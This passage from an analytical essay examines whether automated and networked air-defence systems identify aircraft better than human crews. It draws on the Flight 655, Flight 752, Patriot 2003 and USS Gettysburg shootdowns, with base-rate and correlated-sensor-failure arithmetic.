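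Another crew, on the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same airliner and judged it correctly. The captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat because of how far from Sides it would pass, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. Two of the crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, though the officer they said they had told did not remember this. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying straight at Sides, but he and his crew had much the same data as the crew of Vincennes and reached a better answer without giving the decision to a machine.

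### Flight 752 and a missing connection

The crew of the USS Vincennes had the correct data on board but failed to use them. The people who fired on the aircraft in Tehran in January 2020 seem to have lacked the information that would have identified it.

Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops, and put air-defence units around Tehran on high alert for a counterstrike. About four hours later, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from the city's international airport for Kyiv. An Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps unit fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board.

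Iranian investigators traced the error to the unit's compass alignment. A mobile radar measures an object's direction relative to its own vehicle, so the crew must tell the system which way the vehicle is facing. According to the *Factual Report* of July 2020, the crew failed to realign the system with north after moving it, which put its bearings off by 107 degrees. The final report in March 2021 gave the figure as 105 degrees.

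This error rotates the whole picture around the unit. Distances, speeds and the objects' positions relative to one another stay correct, so the screen may look normal. But an aircraft 10 kilometres away would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. The airliner was coming from the southeast and flying northwest. With about 105 degrees added to both directions, it would have seemed to come from the southwest and fly northeast. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports Iran's finding that the unit mistook the airliner for a hostile aircraft or missile heading for Tehran.

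The centre coordinating Tehran's air defences had cleared the airliner for departure, so it had the information the crew needed. Citing the Iranian investigation, the defence publisher Janes (2020) reported that the unit tried to notify the centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but recordings indicated that the message never arrived. If it had, someone at the centre might have recognised the supposed threat as the flight they had just approved. The operator broke the unit's procedures by firing without waiting for an answer.

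Much of this account still rests on Iran's word. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the explanation plausible but notes that Iran had provided no evidence to support it. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the findings of a Canadian government team that also drew on classified intelligence. The team found the unit's technical specifications consistent with a misalignment and knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator had fired without permission. It found no evidence that jamming had cut the unit off, but thought the command system might have been overloaded.

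The Canadian team rejected Iran's attempt to place all the blame on the operator. Senior officials had stationed missile units on high alert beside a working international airport, kept the airspace open and given airlines no warning. Nine other flights had left the airport that day before Flight 752, four of them after the time when Iran said the unit had moved. Each of those four would probably have appeared in the wrong place on the unit's screen. The team thought it very likely that the unit had contacted its commanders about some of these flights, which would have given them several chances to notice the error.

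### The reply that the network was too weak

Advocates of automation can cite Flight 752 in reply to critics who use such disasters against them. The operator in Tehran had a single misaligned radar, with no modern system combining data from multiple sensors, and his message did not get through. Advocates can argue that many shootdowns happen because units are poorly networked, and that better networking would prevent them. The isolation of some Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 supports the same argument.

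Vincennes also fits it, at least in part. Rogers asked the admiral commanding the American task force to agree to his plan to fire, and the admiral did so after hearing by radio that the aircraft was an F-14. The admiral had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the claim against the track. Some crew members on Sides took the aircraft for an airliner, but their judgment did not reach Rogers in time. A better network could have shown the admiral the recorded climb and given Rogers the assessment from Sides.

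In Tehran, a network could have attached the approved flight plan to the airliner's track and exposed the misalignment. CEC, the US Navy's network, already corrects smaller errors of this kind. Canada's Forensic Team pointed out that bearings sent by the unit's commanders would probably have disagreed with those on the unit's screen. An error of 105 degrees should be easy to find if a person or program compares the two.

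A connection is not enough without that comparison. If the Canadian team is right about the earlier flights, the unit and its commanders exchanged information several times that night and still missed the error. A network that accepted the directions the unit reported without checking them could have made things worse by showing the airliner to everyone else as a second, unexplained aircraft approaching Tehran.

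The reply is therefore a good argument for networks but a much weaker one for letting them decide to fire. A fully automatic unit on the night of Flight 752, with the same alignment error and no contact with the centre, would have had the same false evidence of an attack and no flight plan. Whether it fired would again have depended on its rules, and a rule allowing it to act alone when communications failed would have removed the last safeguard.

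The automation most likely to have saved the flight would have been a lock that kept the launcher from firing until permission arrived, not a system that decided when to fire. Commanders might reject such a lock because an enemy could disable the battery by cutting its communications. That risk is serious when cruise missiles may be on the way, but it comes from restricting the launcher and has little to do with whether a machine or a crew reads the radar better.

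### The losses of 2026

The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 would be useful evidence if investigators had established who fired and why. In its statement, CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or another aircraft.

The press reports that point instead to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot rely on unnamed sources. TWZ (2026), a defence news site, relayed a Wall Street Journal story in which three people familiar with the initial findings said a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. It had reportedly fired three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this but said that the visible damage to one jet, and the survival of everyone aboard all three, suggested small air-to-air missiles.

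A third version came from Iran. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes a television interview, broadcast on 17 June, with three men who claimed to have bombed an American base in Kuwait from two F-5 jets. They said they had flown below 50 feet in radio silence, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the Americans. They had an obvious interest in taking credit. Binnie described the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter as still uncorroborated. In December the Associated Press was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

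If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, one person may have made the same mistake three times within a short period. Advocates of automation could fairly point out that people are also prone to correlated failure, since a pilot who has mistaken one aircraft in a formation for an enemy will probably mistake the others too. But nobody can count the case as evidence for or against premise 2 without knowing what the pilot's radar and IFF equipment showed.

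Even less is public about the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command has attributed the loss to another American aircraft, but only in a preliminary assessment. It added that Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles in the area beforehand. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

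An unnamed American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the F-16, according to KSL's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*, an Associated Press story. The story also reported that the Pentagon would now use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term covers a pilot who misidentified a friendly jet, a weapon that locked onto the wrong object, and a network that labeled a friendly track as hostile. Each would bear differently on premise 2.

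Early official accounts can also be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first description of Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual air corridor. The tapes showed that it was flying more slowly and climbing inside the corridor. The first account repeated the crew's most important errors, so anyone who used it to compare people with machines would have missed them.

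### From human error to machine accuracy

The shootdowns of Flights 655 and 752 killed 466 people, and in both cases people made mistakes that equipment could have caught. A computer would not have reported a descent that wasn't happening, and a program could have compared the Tehran unit's directions with those from another radar. Premise 2 is most convincing for tasks like these, where the correct answer is a measurement or follows from comparing two.

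Identification was a different task, and the evidence about it is less favourable to machines. The correct measurements of Flight 655 made it more likely to be an airliner but did not rule out an attacker. For Flight 752, the decisive fact was that people at the coordination centre had cleared the flight, and an automatic unit would have needed the same connection to receive that information. A computer did not judge whose aircraft it was tracking in either case, so neither case tested how well a computer can do so.

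Shootdowns are also a biased sample of human performance, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a crew that fires on an airliner and very little about one that correctly holds its fire. The day before Flight 655, another American warship, USS Halsey, warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. This was one of about 150 encounters that month in which a ship challenged an aircraft, and Fogarty's report mentions no mistaken shootdown among them. A fair comparison would test a machine on all of these encounters, including those that people handled well, and count both the harmless aircraft it fired on and the attackers it let through.

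## Misclassification when real targets are rare: Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In both airliner disasters, people were the first to misidentify the aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets, killing three aircrew, after a computer reported missiles that did not exist. The Patriot cases test premise 2 more directly because the computer's own rules had to distinguish hostile objects from friendly ones when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

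The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and called its operating protocol "largely automatic". Up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries took part. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a jet was fairly safe from Patriot as long as the computer classified it correctly.

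### How Patriot decides that a track is a missile

Patriot's computer compares each track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different kinds of object. If the track fits a ballistic missile, the computer also predicts where it will land. These predictions seem to have worked well in Iraq. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews held their fire on six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to hit.

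One of the criteria for a hostile missile is the lack of an IFF reply, which is sensible because an enemy missile will not reply. But this means a broken transponder removes the best evidence that an aircraft is friendly and also makes the aircraft look more like a missile.

Criteria broad enough to include unfamiliar models of anti-radiation missile will also include more of the paths that ordinary jets fly. Wherever the programmers set the limits, a track that barely meets them gets the same classification as one that meets them easily. This is much of what Hawley means by calling the algorithms brittle. They work in "a black-and-white world" and leave the ambiguous cases to the operators.

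The Army knew about the problem before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would make up for these errors but never tested the assumption.

When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for an operator to work through each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns. The Army came to rely on the mode.

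The launchers have a separate setting, which became important in the second shootdown. On standby they cannot fire, even if the system is in automatic mode. Once a crew brings a launcher to ready, the system can fire it at any track the computer has already classified as a valid target.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, so they fired. Their missile hit the jet at about 17,900 feet and killed both men on board.

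The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board examined the wreckage and the flight recorder and had statements from British and American witnesses. One of the eight contributing factors it listed was that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met the criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

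The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because it lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed.

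The battery was poorly equipped to catch the error. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the shootdown, mainly attributes the error to the battery's reliance on one source of identification, which failed.

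Investigators disagreed about how much time the crew had. The RAF board said about one minute, while Hawley puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds, though they may have been measuring different intervals. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, and because the board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. As the jet continued its approach, its path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

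The two governments also emphasised different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The RAF board treated the IFF as one of several causes, most of which involved Patriot or how commanders had organised the airspace. But both found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so it is hard to blame this shootdown on a human failure that more automation would have removed. A launcher firing automatically under the same criteria would also have destroyed the Tornado, probably sooner.

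### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

By then some crews had seen many false missile tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs's Texas television team joined a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the team was in the battalion's operations centre when a symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan also had trouble with false tracks before the war, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the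 Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad flew near Karbala, where the same battalion was protecting American troops from an expected chemical attack. An American E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking the jets and reporting them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), which analyses military operations. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and it did not match its tracks to the E-3's.

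Patriot then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and the battalion's command centre all accepted the track as a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, but such agreement is weak evidence if the reports share a cause.

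The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired within seconds and destroyed one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot. The crew could call up the track's flight data to see whether it was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could do so.

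About 100 miles to the south, the label for the other jet on another battery's screen changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said the battery's officers had been ordered to launch but waited to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down the first jet showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. That battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire by itself, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft too.

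Riggs's team had left the battery before the shootdown, so this part of the account depends on people he did not name. If it is accurate, it is some of the war's best evidence against premise 2. The operators had the same data as the computer and, when they had time to look at it, classified the tracks more accurately.

### What the computer got wrong

The main accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on what the error was. CNA describes a misclassification, in which Patriot tracked a real jet and labelled it a ballistic missile. Hawley, in 2017, describes a track with no object behind it, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In this account, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". In a 2007 report, Hawley had called the jet "misclassified",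 which is closer to CNA's version.

In Endsley's terms, CNA describes a level 2 failure, since the system perceived a real object but misunderstood what it was. Hawley's later version describes a level 1 failure, in which the system perceived something that wasn't there. If that version is right, the failure is still a problem for premise 1, but tighter classification criteria might not have solved it. The crew might also have had less chance of catching the error. A misclassified jet's speed should have given it away, but a track created by interference might have had the speed of a missile.

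The accounts also disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. In Central Command's account, as The Washington Post reported it, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare to engage, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. CNA's account fits Hawley's, as it says the operator switched the batteries over and the system then engaged by itself. If Hawley is right, the officer's order to get ready caused the batteries to fire, and that is why the precaution commanders added after the Tornado shootdown did not work.

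The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

These questions may be impossible to settle. The Defense Science Board noted that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Without recordings like those from Vincennes, investigators had to rely much more on what people remembered.

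### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Patriot's record in the war looks very different depending on how one counts. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in about 30 days of fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

American Patriot crews wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or once every 20,500. By that measure, which is closer to what a pilot would want to know before taking off, Patriot was very accurate. But the crews made only 11 engagements in total, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. That rate is closer to what a crew would want to know before firing.

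The gap between them comes from the base rate. Suppose that Patriot had made the same two mistakes in the same number of sorties, but that Iraq had fired many more missiles:

| Real missiles engaged | Friendly sorties | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 41,000 | 2 | about 2% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 2 | about 0.2% |

The system is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, a crew could trust a missile symbol almost completely, but in the first, nearly one missile symbol in five would be wrong. Patriot's automatic mode was designed for a heavy missile attack, and the war in Iraq was closer to the opposite.

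Suppose commanders want at least 95% of engagements to be correct. With nine real missiles, the expected number of wrong engagements would have to be below 0.47, because 9 is 95% of about 9.47. Over 41,000 sorties, that is less than one wrong engagement per 86,000 sorties. Patriot was already right about more than 99.99% of sorties, but it would have needed to make mistakes only about a quarter as often as it did.

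Combining sensors could achieve this in principle. In the earlier example, one object in every 100 was hostile, and if three independent sensors agreed that an object was hostile, it was about 98% likely to be so. With nine missiles among 41,000 sorties, the same agreement would make it only about 56% likely. Agreement from a fourth sensor would raise the figure to about 96%, but a crew that waited for all four to agree would let about three of the nine missiles through.

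The Iraq figures are rough. Not every sortie passed within Patriot's view, so the error rate for those that did was higher than one in 20,500. If only half did, the rate was one in 10,250, and the target for 95% accuracy would be about one in 43,000. The required improvement would still be about fourfold, because both figures change together. But several batteries could observe the same flight many times. The board estimated millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and pointed out that even a very unlikely failure can happen given that many chances.

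Two mistakes are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If every engagement had the same chance of being a mistake, independent of the others, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Another month of the same war could easily have produced anywhere from zero to five shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

More importantly, the 18% counts only the tracks that Patriot fired on. Crews held fire on others, so it doesn't measure how well the computer classified tracks by itself. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, some of them before the invasion. There were 15 real missiles, nine that Patriot engaged and six that it ignored. If there were as few as 200 false tracks, only about 7% of the missiles on the screens were real. An automatic system wouldn't have fired on every false track, since many were probably not heading for anything it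 was defending. But it would have had to reject the rest without help, and the engagement figures are little evidence of whether it could.

### What the automation achieved

Patriot also did its job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage to coalition forces.

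These targets were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The board still judged them somewhat demanding for the system and its crews, because their short range left little time and commanders wanted to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

A missile that got through could have done great harm. Patriot shot down its first missile of the war over Kuwait on 20 March, and Army commanders credited the system with protecting a base there with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A commander who knew in advance that Patriot would stop nine missiles and destroy two friendly jets might still have chosen to use it, depending on how many people the missiles were likely to kill and whether they could be stopped without losing the jets.

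Advocates of automation can also point out that people made many mistakes in the same war. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties in the main phase of fighting, or 17%. In the worst incident, American A-10 pilots who had been told there were no friendly forces in the area attacked a Marine company near Nasiriyah for about 20 minutes. At least 10 Marines died.

This 17% is a share of casualties and Patriot's 18% is a share of engagements, so they aren't directly comparable. The Marines were also on the ground in a confused battle, where identification is harder than in the sky over an enemy with few missiles and no visible air force. A fair test of premise 2 would have human crews and the computer classify the same tracks. The closest thing to such a test in Iraq came when a battery checked the data on the second F/A-18, and its crew did better than the computer.

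The nine successes support the narrower claim that a computer can time the interception of a real ballistic missile in a way no operator could. But most of that benefit does not require letting the computer decide, without a check, that the track is a missile.

### The remedies

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls and proposed a remedy for each. The first was that the encrypted IFF mode performed poorly, which had already been obvious in training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. It wanted the mode repaired and extra protection added, such as safe return corridors, which are routes that air defenders know friendly aircraft will use.

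The second was that the air-defence systems shared too little information. The board wrote that people tend to assume these systems routinely exchange and match their tracks, but the military was "a long way from that vision" and a battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident the misidentification was reversed, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

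Advocates of networked weapons would agree with both of these recommendations, but the third is harder for them to accept. The board concluded that Patriot's automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and called for "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. It recommended this even though it expected future wars to be more demanding, with missiles and hostile aircraft arriving together.

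Working IFF makes a mistake less likely on any given flight. Safe corridors reduce the number of flights that could be mistaken for an attack. More operator control adds a second chance to catch an error, but this helps only if operators can use it.

The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the RAF board's findings, recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The board's criticism of the classification criteria implies another change, limiting them to missiles the enemy is known to have. That would have protected the Tornado, but it would also have made Patriot more likely to miss a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret. Someone would therefore have had to decide how much to rely on intelligence about Iraq's missiles.

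People could have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown at several points well before the launch, for example by setting up return corridors or making sure that the E-3's identification reached the battery. CNA therefore argues that human control should cover the whole process of choosing and engaging targets, and that concentrating on the final decision to fire misses most of these opportunities. This is a good reason to add human control at earlier stages, but a weaker reason to remove the person who makes the final decision, because people planning hours earlier cannot anticipate every false track.

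### Patriot's authority to fire since 2003

The most drastic response came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller gave specific permission. Permission could easily come too late to stop a short-range ballistic missile, so, Hawley writes, the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot down, so the restriction was never tested against one.

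Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place, but it is unclear whether they still are. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives an area air defence commander authority over identification and engagement, but adds that commanders should delegate it "to the lowest practical level" consistent with the rules of engagement and the defence plan. A U.S. Army manual similarly puts Army air-defence fire under the joint commander's directives and delegated authorities. A commander can therefore keep tight control in one theatre and let batteries fire on their own authority in another, so the documents neither confirm nor rule out a general restriction on Patriot.

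### What newer software has changed

The Army also rewrote the software to correct many of the problems that had appeared in Iraq. In 2006 it tested the new version, Post-Deployment Build 6, together with a new command post meant to give crews a fuller picture before they fired. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system had dropped or matched wrongly. The soldiers had not had adequate training for the test, so it is hard to know how much of this the software caused.

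A decade later, Hawley wrote that the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added more oversight to the chain of command and begun teaching trainees to question its classifications. But he also wrote that tests of software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script and crews faced unfamiliar situations.

Raytheon (2015) said that a later version, Post-Deployment Build 8, was better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The company was describing its own product and gave no error rate. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported that an operational test completed in November 2017 supported the decision to field that version, but classified its detailed results. In a flight test the following year, Patriot intercepted both of its ballistic missile targets, which is good evidence that it can hit a missile. To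 judge whether it would do better than in 2003, one would need to know how often it now reports a missile when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying and there is no missile.

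## Sensors that fail together: the USS Gettysburg shootdown

Premise 3 is that a network's remaining errors are no worse than human ones in number, pattern or severity. Crews tend to trust a networked picture because several sources agree on it. Near Karbala in 2003, two Patriot batteries and their command centre wrongly agreed that a missile was coming. The value of agreement depends on how often the sources are wrong at the same time. Two networks whose individual sensors are equally accurate can differ greatly in how often that happens.

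### How often two sensors are wrong together

In a correlated failure, several sensors, systems or people make errors together because the errors share a cause. Suppose two sensors each wrongly report "hostile" for 1% of harmless objects. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of 1% of harmless objects, or one in 10,000.

If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared fault that always affects both, that fault makes both sensors misjudge 0.1% of harmless objects. Their other errors, at 0.9% each, coincide by chance on about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.108%, or one in roughly 925 objects. Joint errors have become almost 11 times as common, but each sensor is as accurate as before, so testing either one by itself would not reveal the difference.

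Adding more sensors does little to help:

| Sensors that must agree | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Extra sensors remove only the errors that coincide by chance, which were already rare. Halving how often the shared fault occurs would help more, because it would cut the joint errors of two sensors to about one in 1,700.

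The shared fraction also changes the earlier example, in which three "hostile" reports meant an object was about 98% likely to be hostile. If a tenth of the false reports had a cause that affected all three sensors, about 50 of the 9,900 harmless objects would set off all three, instead of about one. The probability that an object with three "hostile" reports was hostile would then fall to about 59%.

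Engineers can measure what fraction of errors the sensors share, but only by testing the sensors together many times. In 10,000 harmless flights, they would expect one joint error if the sensors were independent and about 11 if a tenth of the errors were shared. The result would apply only to the causes of error present during the test.

### One report that looks like two

A network can also make one sensor's report look like agreement between several. Suppose a ship's sensor reports that an object is hostile. The ship sends the report directly to a battery on shore and also to an aircraft, which relays it to the same battery. If the battery's computer treats the two messages as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 18 twice. It then displays a 77% chance that the object is hostile, when the evidence supports only 15%. A copy arriving by a third route would raise that figure to 98%.

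The error can grow if the messages travel in a loop. The battery sends its 77% back to the ship, whose computer counts it as confirmation from another unit and raises its own confidence score.

Double counting also distorts position estimates. If a computer averages two copies of one measurement as though they were independent, it will underestimate its error by about 30%. It will then search too small a region for the next report. A correct report may fall outside that region, and the computer may start a second track for the same aircraft.

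People make the same mistake. The admiral who agreed to the Vincennes captain's plan to fire was relying on the same false report of an F-14 as the captain, so his agreement was not an independent second opinion.

### Engineering answers

The simplest remedy is to attach to each report a record of which sensor made it and when, so that a computer can discard copies. Link 16's rule that only one unit transmits each track serves a similar purpose. CEC's exchange of raw measurements also helps, because a computer can count each measurement once. This record is harder to maintain when units share finished tracks, since a single track may combine hundreds of measurements from sources that the receiving unit cannot separate.

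For those cases engineers can use covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines two position estimates safely without knowing how far their errors overlap. For one coordinate, the usual formula for independent estimates is

*1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂*

where *V₁* and *V₂* are the variances of the two estimates (the squares of their typical errors) and *V* is the variance of the result. Covariance intersection replaces it with

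*1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂*

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the computer chooses to make the result as precise as possible. Because the weights add up to one, the method never counts the same information twice. Two estimates with typical errors of 100 feet give a combined error of 100 feet, where the usual formula would give 71.

Covariance intersection keeps most of the benefit of a second viewing angle. In the earlier example of two radars at right angles, it gives an error of about 28 feet in each direction with equal weights, compared with about 20 feet for the usual formula.

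The drawback of covariance intersection is that it also discounts reports that are independent. A version for identities would treat two "hostile" reports of equal strength as one, and leave the probability at 15% even when the correct figure was 77%. The method also relies on each sensor's own estimate of its error. If a radar is badly misaligned and its error estimate doesn't account for that, the method will not correct the result.

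Missile warning uses a stricter safeguard. The United States uses infrared satellites to detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor at launch, and then ground radars to detect the missile in flight. Few natural causes would affect both. Sunlight on clouds, for example, might set off an infrared sensor but would not produce a radar echo.

Even this check can fail if the error enters after the sensors. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system, and several American command centres saw the same massive attack because their screens had the same source. Officers discovered that the attack was false by checking directly with the satellite and radar sites.

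Air defence can only partly copy this arrangement. A low-flying cruise missile may leave defenders about a minute to decide, and if two sensors each detect 90% of hostile objects, requiring both to agree would miss 19% of them.

### What can mislead several sensors at once

Shared software is probably the most important common cause of failure in a networked defence. Three good sensors provide no protection if the program that combines their reports mislabels what they detect, and every unit that runs the program has the same fault.

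A crew that loses a data link may simultaneously lose remote radar tracks, other units' identifications and the positions that friendly aircraft broadcast about themselves. This can leave some of the aircraft around them without a label.

Jamming can have the same effect. Link 16 and IFF both use frequencies between 960 and 1,215 megahertz, well below those of the main Aegis radar. A jammer powerful enough to block that band could remove the two main ways friendly aircraft identify themselves, while the ship's radar still tracked them precisely. The crew might not realise that the missing replies had one cause.

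An enemy can also build a decoy to deceive several sensors at once. A small drone can carry a reflector that gives it the radar echo of a much larger aircraft, a heat source for infrared cameras, and a transmitter that imitates a known radar. If a decoy deceives the radar 80% of the time and the infrared camera 70% of the time, it deceives both at least half the time, however independent their ordinary errors are. Requiring more kinds of sensor to agree makes the decoy more expensive, but an enemy who knows the requirement can decide whether the decoy is worth the cost. An attacker that imitates an airliner's route and IFF code defeats two checks with one plan.

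Recognition programs trained on the same data can share a weakness. If the training recordings include very few friendly jets descending toward a carrier without an IFF reply, each program may learn to treat such a jet as a cruise missile. The developers might not notice if they test the programs on recordings from the same collection.

Each of these causes can make a reassuring test result misleading, because sensors that fail separately on a test range may fail together in a war.

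### The night of 21 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had much of the equipment that advocates of networked defence recommend, including Aegis, Link 16, CEC and Mode 5 (the current encrypted form of IFF). It was responsible for air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and narrowly missed another. Both aircrews survived.

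The Navy released a redacted investigation almost a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Fuller accounts also describe a series of equipment faults.

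Some of these faults were well known. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to work with other units, including for identification and mutual tracking. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation, reports an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF failed and the crew reset it five times without telling the strike group.

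According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the display sometimes showed old IFF data or no Mode 5 replies, and the system sometimes did not match IFF information to CEC's tracks. Even a correct reply can be useless if it isn't matched to the aircraft that sent it.

That evening the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 on the cruiser was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. UTC. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to express concern.

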